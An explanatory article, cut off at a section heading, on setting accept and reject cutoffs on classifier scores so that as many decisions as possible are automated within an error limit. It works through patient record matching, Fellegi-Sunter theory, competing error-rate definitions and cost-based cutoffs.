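# Human-review triage on classifier scores: automating as many decisions as an error limit allows

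## How a score sorts cases into accept, reject and human review

Human-review triage divides a large number of yes-or-no decisions between a computer program and people. The program, called a classifier, has learned from past examples to give each new case a score, a number that is higher the more likely the answer is yes. Cases with very high scores get an automatic yes, cases with very low scores get an automatic no, and people decide the rest. Banks can use it to look for fraud, hospitals to sort scans, and online platforms to moderate posts.

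The operator of such a system usually has an error limit, the highest rate of wrong automatic decisions they will tolerate, and wants to automate as many cases as possible without exceeding it. They do this mainly by adjusting two thresholds, the score below which the system automatically rejects a case and the score above which it automatically accepts one.

### Two ways to get a patient record wrong

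Matching patient records illustrates the method well because the question is easy to state (do these two records belong to the same person?) and either wrong answer can hurt someone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed hospitals, doctors' practices and software vendors about it. GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2019) describes software that links two records automatically when their details are identical or very similar, and flags other potential matches for staff to check by hand. These details often don't identify a patient reliably, because patients give nicknames, move house and change surnames, and twins share a birth date and an address. Some providers fill in an unknown Social Security number with nines and others with zeros, so two missing numbers can look like two different ones.

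A false merge puts two people's histories into one file. GAO's examples of harm from inaccurate matching include a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff did not resuscitate because they were following another patient's do-not-resuscitate order. False merges are also hard to undo. In *Registration Mistakes Can Harm Patients Clinically* (2020), Lorraine Possanza of the patient-safety organisation ECRI said that after a wrong match "the errors cascade" and put both patients at risk.

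A missed match leaves one person's history split between two files, and a doctor who opens one may not see an allergy noted in the other. In February 2026 BMJ Group reported on a study of 12 hospitals in one US health system, which compared 1,698 patients who had duplicate records with 4,388 similar patients who did not. Among patients with duplicates, 11% died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. But the researchers could not account for how many diagnoses each patient had, or how often each had sought care. Very sick patients register more often, and each registration can create a duplicate, so some of the gap is probably due to sicker patients having more duplicates rather than to harm caused by the duplicates.

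### Where the score comes from

Comparing two files of 100,000 records each would mean checking ten billion pairs, so large systems first use a coarse test to pick out candidates. For example, CDC's *Record Linker*, an open-source tool from the US public health agency, looks for matches to a Jonathan Smith among records whose first name starts with "Jona" and whose surname starts with "Smit". It then compares each candidate in more detail and gives it a "Link Score". A true match that fails the coarse test never gets a score, so changing the cutoffs can't recover it.

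The classic method for computing the score comes from Fellegi and Sunter's 1969 paper, *Theory for Record Linkage*. For each field on the two records, it calculates how much more often the observed result occurs among true matches than among non-matches. If the birth date agrees in 95% of true matches and in one non-match out of 10,000, agreement on it has a ratio of 9,500. If sex agrees in 98% of true matches and in half of all non-matches, agreement on it has a ratio of about 2. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios. Agreement on a rare surname adds more than agreement on a common one, a disagreement subtracts, and a missing name adds nothing. Adding the logarithms is right only if mistakes in one field are independent of mistakes in another. Fellegi and Sunter stated this assumption openly and thought the method could still work when it was violated.

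A sum of logarithms puts pairs in order, from least to most likely to match, but it should not be read as a probability. Ranking is how well a score orders cases, whatever numbers it uses. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, agree with the actual outcomes, so about 70% of all pairs scored near 0.70 should be matches. A score can rank well without being calibrated. *Patient $match*, from the software company Medplum, describes the company's match score as "intentionally not a probability". Medplum grades some candidates as "probable" from a score of 0.65 upwards, but this does not mean that 65% of them are the right patient.

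In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of systems that can decline to decide, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) say that good ranking is often enough for placing cutoffs. They also point out that a case may deserve human attention because it is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Common kinds of classifier register only the ambiguity, and no choice of cutoff fixes this. For example, records from a clinic with an unfamiliar way of writing names could all get confidently low scores.

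### Two cutoffs, three bands

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, write the rule in a form that leaves no case over. With a score *s*, a lower cutoff *l* and an upper cutoff *u*:

- if *s* < *l*, reject automatically;
- if *l* ≤ *s* < *u*, send the case to a person;
- if *s* ≥ *u*, accept automatically.

The score sorts cases into a reject band, a review band and an accept band. Coverage is the share of all cases in the two automatic bands, reject and accept.

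People who link health records have long worked this way. HCUP's *Record Linkage Concepts*, a 2014 set of training slides from a US federal health-data programme, describes the rule with an upper and a lower cutoff and "clerical review" of the pairs between them. HL7's *MatchGrade*, part of a current standard for exchanging health data, uses the same division. Software may automatically treat a record graded "certain" as a full match. A "probable" candidate may need further review, for instance by a human, and a "possible" one should get it. The fourth grade, "certainly-not", is for records known not to match.

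### Ten thousand pairs

Suppose a hospital group takes a random sample of 10,000 candidate pairs from its own files, and staff determine whether the two records in each pair belong to the same person. The classifier was not trained on any of these pairs, so they can serve as validation data, which are labelled cases used to choose or check cutoffs. Classifiers tend to perform better on their training cases than on new ones, so training cases would make the classifier look better than it is. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

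| Range | Score | Pairs | True matches | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00–0.02 | 6,000 | 6 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.02–0.10 | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| C | 0.10–0.50 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| D | 0.50–0.90 | 500 | 350 | 70% |
| E | 0.90–0.98 | 300 | 282 | 94% |
| F | 0.98–1.00 | 200 | 198 | 99% |
| All | | 10,000 | 1,166 | 11.7% |

The bottom right figure in the table is the base rate, the share of true matches among all cases. It matters when judging any error rate, because a program that rejected every pair would be wrong only 11.7% of the time. The score ranks cases fairly well, since the share of matches rises from each range to the next. It is also fairly well calibrated at this coarse scale, since each share lies inside its own score range.

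With a single cutoff at 0.50 and no human review, the hospital rejects everything in A, B and C and misses 6 + 80 + 250 = 336 matches. It accepts everything in D, E and F, which produces 150 + 18 + 2 = 170 false merges. The total is 506 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 5.1%.

Most of those errors are in the middle of the scale. Setting the lower cutoff at 0.10 and the upper one at 0.98 rejects A and B, accepts F, and sends C, D and E to staff. The automatic bands now hold 8,200 pairs, a coverage of 82%, and the automatic errors drop to 88 (86 missed matches and 2 false merges). Staff review the other 1,800 pairs, of which 882, nearly half, are matches. These are the pairs on which the score is least useful, and total errors stay at 88 only if staff make no mistakes.

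### What a wider review band buys

The cutoffs can be set anywhere. The next table starts with no human review and widens the review band between the cutoffs one range at a time. Its last column is the pooled error, meaning wrong automatic decisions divided by all automatic decisions.

| Ranges sent to staff | Pairs reviewed | Coverage | Automatic errors | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% | 506 | 5.06% |
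| D | 500 | 95% | 356 | 3.75% |
| C, D | 1,500 | 85% | 106 | 1.25% |
| C, D, E | 1,800 | 82% | 88 | 1.07% |
| B, C, D, E | 3,800 | 62% | 8 | 0.13% |
| B, C, D, E, F | 4,000 | 60% | 6 | 0.10% |

Each step adds review work, because every pair that leaves an automatic band goes to a person. The number of automatic errors can only fall or stay the same, since moving a cutoff outwards removes decisions from the program and adds none. But the number of reviews needed to prevent each error rises steeply, from about three in range D to four in C, about 17 in E, 25 in B and 100 in F. Range A would require a thousand.

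The pooled error is a rate, so sending more pairs to staff doesn't always lower it. It falls only when those pairs have a higher error rate than the automatic decisions as a whole. If the hospital adds range F to the pairs sent to staff under the 82% policy, staff review 200 more pairs. This removes two errors and 198 correct decisions from the automatic total, and the pooled error rises slightly, from 88 in 8,200 (1.073%) to 86 in 8,000 (1.075%). The increase could be large if the score ranked pairs badly.

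Muric and Minton found the same diminishing returns in simulations of 10,000 cases, with most scores near 0 or 1. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of accepted cases that are truly positive with the share of truly positive cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. With a fifth of all cases going to reviewers, the best pair of cutoffs gave an F1 of about 0.93, and each further increase in review added less. On scores from their own company's record-matching system, F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review.

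Muric and Minton had no true labels for the pairs behind that last figure. They calculated the expected errors from the scores alone, assuming that reviewers are never wrong and that the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that a pair accepted at 0.99 counts as one hundredth of a false merge. The figure depends heavily on how the scores are distributed, since a classifier that scores nearly every pair close to 0 or 1 leaves little for people to review. It is not evidence that the classifier was right about the pairs with those extreme scores.

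### Where the rule came from

The idea began with machines for reading print. In 1957 C. K. Chow described an optimum character reader with one output channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for signals it should not try to identify. One of the goals he considered was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates, which makes it possible to compute the error rate from the rejections alone. Fellegi and Sunter had meanwhile fixed the tolerable levels of both errors instead, and looked for the rule that leaves the fewest pairs as a "possible link", because those pairs need "expensive manual linkage operations". They proved that two cutoffs on their ratio achieve this, and added that if many pairs fall between the cutoffs, the whole linkage process is "of doubtful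 utility".

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Coverage is the probability that the classifier decides a case, and risk is the average loss over the cases it does decide. If every error counts as 1, risk is the pooled error. They imagined a system that takes an error limit, such as 2%, and returns a classifier that stays within it with the greatest possible coverage. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) treats this as one of two standard problems and calls it "bounded-improvement". The other, "bounded-abstention", is Chow's version, where coverage is fixed and error is minimised. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed a case with noise-free data in which a linear classifier that must guarantee zero error has to decline every decision.

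The word "reject" often confuses newcomers to this literature. Chow and most researchers after him, including Hendrickx and colleagues throughout their survey, use it to mean giving no answer. In record matching or content moderation, a rejected case is one that got an automatic no. The 82% policy therefore has a rejection rate of 18% in Chow's sense, although the hospital automatically turns down 80% of its pairs.

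## Deciding which errors to limit

An operator who sets an error limit of 2% must also define which errors count and what they are a percentage of. The limit can cover false merges, missed matches or both. The operator can measure these errors as a percentage of the software's own decisions, of all true matches, or of every pair that enters the system. In the hospital example, these choices determine whether the software decides 62% of pairs or 85%.

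### Six error rates for the same cutoffs

The table shows six error rates for three policies. The last row also includes mistakes by reviewers, who are assumed to misjudge 4% of the pairs they review.

| Rate | Formula | C, D to staff | C, D, E to staff | B, C, D, E to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | automatic decisions ÷ all cases | 85% | 82% | 62% |
| Pooled error | wrong automatic decisions ÷ all automatic decisions | 106/8,500 = 1.25% | 88/8,200 = 1.07% | 8/6,200 = 0.13% |
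| Band error, accept band | false accepts ÷ automatic accepts | 20/500 = 4.0% | 2/200 = 1.0% | 2/200 = 1.0% |
| Band error, reject band | missed positives ÷ automatic rejects | 86/8,000 = 1.08% | 86/8,000 = 1.08% | 6/6,000 = 0.10% |
| Missed-positive rate | missed positives ÷ all true positives | 86/1,166 = 7.4% | 86/1,166 = 7.4% | 6/1,166 = 0.5% |
| False-accept rate | false accepts ÷ all true negatives | 20/8,834 = 0.23% | 2/8,834 = 0.02% | 2/8,834 = 0.02% |
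| Workflow error | (wrong automatic decisions + reviewers' errors) ÷ all cases | 166/10,000 = 1.66% | 160/10,000 = 1.60% | 160/10,000 = 1.60% |

Under a 2% limit on pooled error, the hospital can automate A, B, E and F, which gives 85% coverage. Adding C or D would break the limit. But 4% of the automatic merges are false. The pooled error is still low because the 8,000 automatic rejections are nearly all correct and far outnumber the 500 merges. It would stay within 2% even if 84 of the merges were false.

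A 2% limit on each band sends range E back to staff and lowers coverage to 82%. The software can still miss 7.4% of all true matches, because the 86 matches it rejects are a small share of its 8,000 rejections but a much larger share of the 1,166 matches. A 1% limit on missed matches stops the software from rejecting range B. This limit would not be enough by itself, because the hospital could reject A, merge the other 4,000 pairs and miss only 0.5% of matches, but make 2,840 false merges. Together, the two limits leave only A and F automated, for a coverage of 62%.

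Fellegi and Sunter limit the missed-positive rate and the false-accept rate. When most pairs are not matches, the false-accept rate can be low even if many merges are false. A 2% limit on this rate would let the hospital merge D, E and F automatically, and 170 of those 1,000 merges, or 17%, would be false.

Only the workflow error counts mistakes made by staff. In the table, it doesn't improve when coverage falls from 82% to 62%, because sending range B to staff prevents 80 missed matches, but staff who are wrong 4% of the time make 80 mistakes on its 2,000 pairs.

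In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) also divide the number of mistakes by all cases, but they count only the software's mistakes. They call the result "generalized risk" and recommend it for comparing classifiers across many cutoffs. For a system with fixed cutoffs, they think pooled error is more informative to a patient about a decision the software has made. Generalized risk can't rise when cases move to staff, but it can make a bad system look good. A system that automates 1% of its cases and gets them all wrong has a generalized risk of 1%.

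These denominators are easy to mix up. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested triage on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The abstract reports that 0.5% of errors escaped review, but the paper defines this figure as escaped errors divided by all cases, not by all errors. Because the system decided only 14% of cases automatically, the same errors make up 3.2% of its automatic decisions. They are also 3.7% of the errors it would have made with no review.

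Band errors depend on the base rate, even when the classifier's error rates on positives and on negatives stay the same. *A 3-Tier AI Model for COVID-19 Triage Using Pharyngeal Images* describes a system that puts 6.1% of infected patients in its "low" tier. In the paper's simulation, 1.6% of "low" results are wrong when 5% of patients have COVID, and 3.3% are wrong when 10% do. An operator who limits band error therefore also has to monitor the base rate.

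The two bands don't need the same error limit. In *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis*, software sorted 13,192 patients by their risk of liver cancer. It was right for 99.0% of the patients it called low-risk but only 28.67% of those it called high-risk. The high-risk error rate can be acceptable if the label means that a doctor takes a closer look, but it would be indefensible if the label led straight to treatment.

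### When positives are rare

A pooled limit is weakest when one of the two answers is rare. If the limit is *L*, the software can miss as many positives as *L* times the number of automatic decisions. Dividing by the number of true positives gives the most that the limit can guarantee:

missed-positive rate ≤ *L* × coverage ÷ base rate

In the hospital example, a 2% pooled limit at 85% coverage guarantees only that the software misses at most 14.6% of matches. If the base rate is below the limit, the software can reject every case and still meet the limit.

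Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, used a pooled limit in this situation. The cases were contract clauses, and only about 0.6% were positive, meaning that they gave enough evidence of compliance with a given rule. Atri trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with positives given 200 times the usual weight. For each classifier, Atri tried a 20-by-20 grid of lower and upper cutoffs on validation data and kept the pair with the highest coverage among those with a pooled error of at most 2%. The results are averages over five training runs.

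| | Ordinary training | Positives weighted 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage on validation clauses | 97% | 97.4% |
| Coverage on test clauses | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Pooled error on validation clauses | 0.17% | 0% |
| Pooled error on test clauses | 1.15% | 3.18% |
| Test error with no review band | 0.90% | 3.02% |
| Test error from rejecting everything | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Rejecting every clause would have met the limit at full coverage, with fewer errors than either classifier made, but it would have found none of the relevant clauses.

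The weighted classifier exceeded the error limit on the test clauses. Some deterioration is normal, because the search favours cutoffs that happen to suit the validation data. A jump from 0% to 3.18% seems too large for that alone, unless the validation set was small.

The review band did not reduce errors for either classifier. With ordinary training, wrong automatic decisions made up about 1.13% of all test clauses, more than the 0.90% without review. Sending cases to people can't create automatic errors, so the new procedure must also have changed the answer on some clauses that the single cutoff got right.

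Atri acknowledges as a limitation that the review band "does not yet reduce global error." According to the paper, the classifier was already so accurate that removing the hardest 2–4% of clauses could make little difference. Atri sees the gain as operational, because a compliance team can now organize its work around a small, explicit group of uncertain clauses. This is a fair point about workflow, but the classifier's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because rejecting everything is even more accurate.

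Atri also argues that in compliance screening, finding nearly all positives often matters more than avoiding false alarms. With a single cutoff, the weighted classifier found 97.5% of positives and the ordinary one found 20%, yet the ordinary classifier looks much better when judged by pooled error. One of Atri's proposals for future work is to constrain false negatives as well as automatic error, which would address this problem directly.

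### Separate limits for each class

Rare and difficult classes cause the same trouble when there are more than two possible answers. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2021) studied software that sorts 30-second stretches of sleep recording into wakefulness and four stages of sleep. The N1 stage is usually the hardest to recognise, and it made up about 5% of the stretches in one of the paper's two sleep datasets. A 5% limit on overall error held in both datasets, but the error on N1 was extremely high.

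SCRIB gives each class its own cutoff and its own limit. It searches for the cutoffs that leave the fewest cases to people, with a heavy penalty for any class that exceeds its limit. With a 10% limit for every class in the same dataset, SCRIB exceeded the class limits by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 16.9 for a method that controlled only the overall error.

SCRIB divides the errors on a class by the number of members of that class that the software decides itself, so sending cases to staff can raise the error rate without adding any errors. In the hospital example, the software decides 566 true matches when it automates A, B, E and F, and it misses 86 of them, or 15%. If range E goes to staff, the software still misses 86, but the rate doubles to 30% because 282 correct merges leave the denominator.

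Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, instead measure errors as a share of all members of each class, so the figure stays at 7.4% in both cases. This measure is better for a hospital that wants to know how many matches its software loses. Kalan and colleagues trace similar limits for two classes to Hanczar and Dougherty (2008) and Lei (2014).

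Such limits can leave many cases undecided. With limits of 5% on both classes, Kalan and colleagues' best method left 26% of patients undecided in a small dataset on spinal conditions and 43% of cases undecided in a dataset of simulated telescope readings. Lei's older method left 35% and 60% undecided, respectively. Error rates in these tests averaged close to 5%, and some were slightly above it.

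Class limits also require enough labelled examples of the rare class. Only about a tenth of Saka's court cases ended with no violation. When Saka repeatedly split the 1,000 cases in half, using one half to set cutoffs and the other to test them, the error exceeded its limit in 46% of splits for the rare class and 1.5% for the common class.

### Weighting errors by severity

An operator can give each kind of error a weight and limit the average weighted error, instead of setting separate limits. The usual formulas allow this. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) defines the risk on automatic decisions using any bounded measure of loss, and Traub and colleagues point out that giving every error the same weight is often a poor choice.

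Suppose the hospital decides that a false merge is ten times as bad as a missed match, and assigns them 10 points and 1 point. Automating A, B, E and F then gives 20 × 10 + 86 = 286 points, or 0.034 per automatic decision. Sending E to staff reduces the total to 106 points, or 0.013 per automatic decision. A limit of 0.02 points per automatic decision would rule out the first policy and allow the second, much as a limit on each band does.

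The weights can also vary from case to case, so that a false merge involving a do-not-resuscitate order counts for more than one between two nearly empty files. But a weighted limit lets the software trade one kind of error for another. If a false merge counts ten times as much as a missed match, the software can make one more false merge for every ten missed matches it avoids. If nobody would accept that trade, the hospital should keep separate limits. It could also give reviews a weight, as well as errors, and minimise the weighted total with no error limit.

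### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these rates depend on knowing the right answers, which come from people who sometimes make mistakes. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, had two reviewers independently judge each of 62,000 pairs of health records. The reviewers disagreed on 3.9% of pairs, and a third reviewer settled these. One of the two must be wrong in every disagreement, so a single reviewer was wrong about 2% of the time on average, or more if both sometimes made the same mistake. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three reviewers of the same 20,433 records found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches, and their consensus was 3,191.

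Suppose the software disagrees with the labels on a share *m* of its automatic decisions, and the labels are wrong on a share *e* of those same cases. The software's true error rate can be anywhere from |*m* − *e*| to *m* + *e*. The operator can be sure of meeting an error limit only if *m* + *e* is no higher than that limit. If *e* alone is higher, the operator cannot use those labels to verify that the software complies.

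Wrong labels can make accurate software fail an error limit. *Comparing record linkage software programs and algorithms using real-world data* treated two records as a match if they had the same medical record number. Of 30,536 pairs that agreed on name, birth date and gender, 809 (2.6%) counted as errors because their numbers were missing or different. The researchers checked 86 of the 809 by hand and concluded that these were probably the same people. An accept band of these 30,536 pairs would have failed a 2% limit even though almost all of its matches were correct.

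Wrong labels can also make bad software pass a test. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had a team inspect all 400,000 scanned documents in a popular benchmark and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The best published classifier disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of documents, so it must be reproducing most of the mistakes. Roughly half of the mislabelled documents fit none of the benchmark's categories. Others were wrong in a consistent direction. Of the mislabelled "letters" that the team could assign to another category, 84% were memos. A classifier can learn such a pattern from its training data and then score well for repeating it.

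Label errors matter much less for a weak classifier. *TamilEOT* (2026) estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right, and warns that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labeller's mistakes. Its best model scores 86.1%, well below 97.1%. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) attributes only 11% of one model's errors to disputed labels.

Triage is more sensitive to label errors because the software makes the fewest mistakes on cases in the automatic bands. In range A of the hospital example, staff found six matches among 6,000 pairs. If they mislabel one pair in a thousand, all six could be labelling mistakes.

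Having two people label each pair, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces the problem. Re-examining every automatic decision that conflicts with its label also helps. Staff should recheck a random sample of the decisions that match their labels too, or the mistakes that software and labellers share will stay hidden. *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review* recommends reporting how the pairs were sampled, how reviewers were trained and how they resolved disagreements.

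### Writing the limit down

The error limit in record matching has often been vague. Resnick (2017) describes the aim as an upper cutoff above which pairs are "almost certainly" matches and a lower one below which they are almost certainly not, and concedes that this is "quite indefinite". A vague limit lets people wait for the results and then choose an error rate that seems to satisfy it. For example, when the hospital automates A, B, E and F, four of the six error rates in the first table are below 2%, and anyone who wants to launch the system can quote one of those.

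The operator should therefore write the limit down before seeing any results. For the hospital, it could read:

- Of the pairs that the software merges, at most 2% belong to different people.
- Of the pairs that it rejects, at most 2% belong to the same person.
- Of all true matches among the candidate pairs, it rejects at most 1%.

The document should also say who labels the pairs, what period the limit covers, how much statistical confidence the hospital requires, and whether the limit must hold separately for particular groups of patients. These rates are measured only "among the candidate pairs", so they leave out any matches lost in the coarse test.

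A small change to an error limit can greatly change how many decisions can be automated. If the hospital lowered its limit on missed matches from 1% to 0.5%, the software could no longer reject range A, which contains 0.51% of all matches. Coverage would fall from 62% to 2%, although a finer cutoff inside range A would probably recover much of the loss. Kalan and colleagues construct an extreme example in which no case needs review if both error rates may equal their limits, but every case does if both rates must be even slightly lower.

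The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if no useful cutoffs meet the limit. The simplest rule is to close any band that fails and send its cases to staff, since an empty band contains no errors. If the limit on false merges were 0.5%, for example, even range F would fail. The software would merge nothing, but it could still reject A and B under the 2% limit on rejections if the hospital had set no limit on missed matches. The hospital can also set a minimum coverage below which the software isn't worth running. If it decides to loosen the limit instead, it should record why and test the new cutoffs on freshly labelled pairs.

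Closing the bands can push workflow error above its limit. If staff get 4% of pairs wrong, sending them every pair makes the workflow error rate 4%, which exceeds a 2% limit that all three policies in the first table would meet.

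## Why two cutoffs are the best rule, and where costs put them

So far the hospital has used two cutoffs because they are simple. They are also the best rule if the score gives the true probability that a pair matches. This holds whether the hospital puts a price on errors, limits how often they happen, or can do only a fixed number of reviews, but the cutoffs are different in each case.

### Putting a price on errors

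Suppose a missed match does as much harm as the cost of 10 reviews, and a false merge as much as 50. Take a pair that matches with probability *p*. Rejecting it is a mistake only if it matches, so rejection costs 10*p* on average. Accepting it is a mistake only if it doesn't match, so acceptance costs 50(1 − *p*). A review costs 1 whatever *p* is, as long as reviewers are never wrong. Rejection is therefore cheaper than review when *p* is below 0.10, and acceptance is cheaper than review when *p* is above 0.98. In general:

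lower cutoff = cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

upper cutoff = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a false accept)

These prices lead to the hospital's 82% policy. The table shows what each range would cost if the hospital rejected, reviewed or accepted every pair in it.

| Range | Reject all | Review all | Accept all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6,000 | 299,700 | reject |
| B | 800 | 2,000 | 96,000 | reject |
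| C | 2,500 | 1,000 | 37,500 | review |
| D | 3,500 | 500 | 7,500 | review |
| E | 2,820 | 300 | 900 | review |
| F | 1,980 | 200 | 100 | accept |

The cheapest options add up to 2,760. Accepting E automatically would raise the total to 3,360, and reviewing B would raise it to 3,960.

Adding more cutoffs would not reduce the total cost. As *p* rises, the cost of rejection rises linearly, the cost of acceptance falls linearly, and the cost of review stays constant. Each option therefore has the lowest cost over a single range of *p*, and choosing a different option for any pair in that range would increase the cost.

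We can also use the formulas in reverse, to infer from a cutoff how an operator weighs errors against reviews. An operator who sets the upper cutoff at 0.90 is treating a false merge as no worse than ten reviews, perhaps without realising it.

### When review is worth paying for

If reviews are expensive enough, the two cutoffs meet and the review band disappears. The band exists only if:

cost of a review < (cost of a miss × cost of a false accept) ÷ (cost of a miss + cost of a false accept)

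For the hospital, the right-hand side is 500 ÷ 60, or about 8.3. Without review, the most expensive pair to decide has a *p* of 0.83, where rejecting and accepting both cost 8.3. If a review costs more than 8.3, it is never worthwhile, and the hospital should use a single cutoff at 0.83.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas that cover both situations. In the paper's example, a review costs 1, a false positive 5 and a false negative 20, which puts the cutoffs at 0.05 and 0.80. Because missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, the program needs stronger evidence to reject than to accept, which is the opposite of the hospital's position.

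They also simulated such a system on a heart-disease dataset of 918 patients. They set the cost of a review at 1 and made a false negative cost at least twice as much as a false positive. They then chose the cutoffs with the lowest total cost on one part of the data and applied them to another. The classifiers sent about 28–43% of patients to manual review when a false positive cost 4, 48–60% when it cost 8, and 60–71% when it cost 12. These shares are high partly because the researchers had deliberately flipped about a fifth of the training labels, which made the classifiers less certain.

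Chow's rule is the same calculation with both errors costing 1 and a review costing *c*. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it, the classifier outputs yes if *p* is above 1 − *c*, outputs no if *p* is below *c*, and otherwise abstains. Review is worthwhile only if *c* is below one half, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time. The paper also points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, only where it falls relative to the cutoffs. If *c* is 0.2, a case gets an automatic yes whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

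Put another way, Chow's rule sends a person every case whose risk, the probability that the likelier answer is wrong, is above *c*. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, used this to derive a ceiling on the share of cases reviewed. Each reviewed case would otherwise have added at least *c* to the expected number of errors, so the share can't exceed the error rate without review, divided by *c*. At a *c* of 0.10, the hospital's ceiling is 5.06% ÷ 0.10, or about 51%. The actual share is only 15% (ranges C and D), so the ceiling is loose, but an operator can calculate it from a single error rate.

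Chow also found that the threshold determines how many errors each additional review prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) shows that if you plot the error rate against the abstention rate, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the threshold at that point. If the threshold is 0.04, one more review prevents 0.04 errors on average, or one error for every 25 additional reviews.

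Chow could therefore calculate the error rate from abstentions alone. If the hospital gradually lowers *c* from one half to zero, range D, with 5% of all pairs, goes to staff when *c* passes 0.30, which removes 0.30 × 5% = 1.5 percentage points of error. C then removes 2.5 points, E 0.18, B 0.8, F 0.02 and A 0.06. The total is 5.06%, which equals the error rate without review. Once the probabilities are known, the calculation needs no labelled cases, but it is only as accurate as those probabilities.

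### Fixing both error rates

The harm from an error and the effort of a review are hard to weigh against each other when they are measured in different units, such as injuries to patients and hours of staff time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives this as a reason to limit errors instead of weighing the two.

Fellegi and Sunter did so for record matching. They fixed the false-accept rate and the missed-positive rate. The ratio behind their match score is called the likelihood ratio. Their theorem is:

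*Among all rules with the same false-accept rate and the same missed-positive rate, none sends a smaller share of pairs to clerical review than the rule that accepts the pairs with the highest likelihood ratios, rejects those with the lowest, and reviews the rest.*

Kelley, in *Advances in Record Linkage Methodology*, works through a small example with three fields. Surnames agree in 90% of matches and 5% of non-matches, first names in 85% and 10%, and sex in 95% and 45%. If the fields are independent, the eight possible results look like this:

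| Fields that agree | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 47.0% | 0.002 |
| Sex | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0.04 |
| First name | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.08 |
| Surname | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.27 |
| First name and sex | 8.1% | 4.3% | 1.9 |
| Surname and sex | 12.8% | 2.0% | 6.3 |
| Surname and first name | 3.8% | 0.3% | 14 |
| All three | 72.7% | 0.2% | 323 |

Kelley limits both error rates to 5%. The program can reject the top four rows, which contain 2.6% of matches, and accept the bottom three, which contain 2.5% of non-matches. Only pairs that agree on first name and sex but not on surname go to a clerk. Rejecting those pairs too would raise the missed-positive rate to 10.7%, and accepting them would raise the false-accept rate to 6.8%.

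Comparing Fellegi and Sunter's rule with any other rule that has the same two error rates shows why the theorem holds. Both rules accept the same share of non-matches. Fellegi and Sunter's rule accepts the results with the highest ratios, which contain the most matches per non-match, so it accepts at least as many matches as the other rule. Both rules also reject the same share of matches. The remaining matches go to review, so Fellegi and Sunter's rule sends no more matches to review than the other rule does. The same argument, starting from the lowest ratios, shows that it sends no more non-matches to review either.

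The rule is best for matches and non-matches separately, so it is best whatever share of pairs are matches (the base rate). Fellegi and Sunter note that the base rate would matter if the operator limited errors as a share of all pairs.

The theorem requires both error rates to equal the specified values exactly, which is hard when many pairs have the same score. Kelley's cutoffs leave about half of each 5% allowance unused. To use the rest, Fellegi and Sunter's rule decides some tied pairs at random. In Kelley's example, it would accept 58% of the pairs that agree only on first name and sex, reject 30% and send 12% to review.

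A hospital should not merge patient records at random, and it doesn't have to. Fellegi and Sunter also showed that any two cutoffs on the ratio are the best rule for the error rates they produce. Kelley's cutoffs are therefore the best rule for rates of 2.5% and 2.6%. A score with more distinct values has fewer ties, so it can get closer to the error limits without random decisions.

The two cutoffs can be set independently as long as they don't cross. The false-accept limit sets the upper cutoff, and the missed-positive limit sets the lower one. Separate limits on the error in each band work the same way. The cutoffs cross only if the limits are so loose that some pairs could be accepted or rejected without exceeding either limit. For example, with a 7% limit on false accepts, Kelley's program could accept the disputed pairs and leave nothing to review. Fellegi and Sunter exclude such combinations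 of limits from the theorem because the operator could lower at least one error rate without adding any reviews.

A cutoff on the likelihood ratio is also a cutoff on *p*, because a pair's odds of being a match equal its ratio times the odds of a match in the whole set of pairs. The ratio that corresponds to a given *p* therefore depends on the base rate. With the hospital's 1,166 matches and 8,834 non-matches, a *p* of 0.98 corresponds to a ratio of about 370. If only 1% of pairs matched, the same *p* would require a ratio of about 4,850. A hospital that sets its cutoffs by the costs of errors has to move its ratio cutoffs when the base rate changes, but one that fixes the two error rates can keep the same cutoffs, provided that matches and non-matches still look the same as before.

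### Why a pooled limit lets risky cases through

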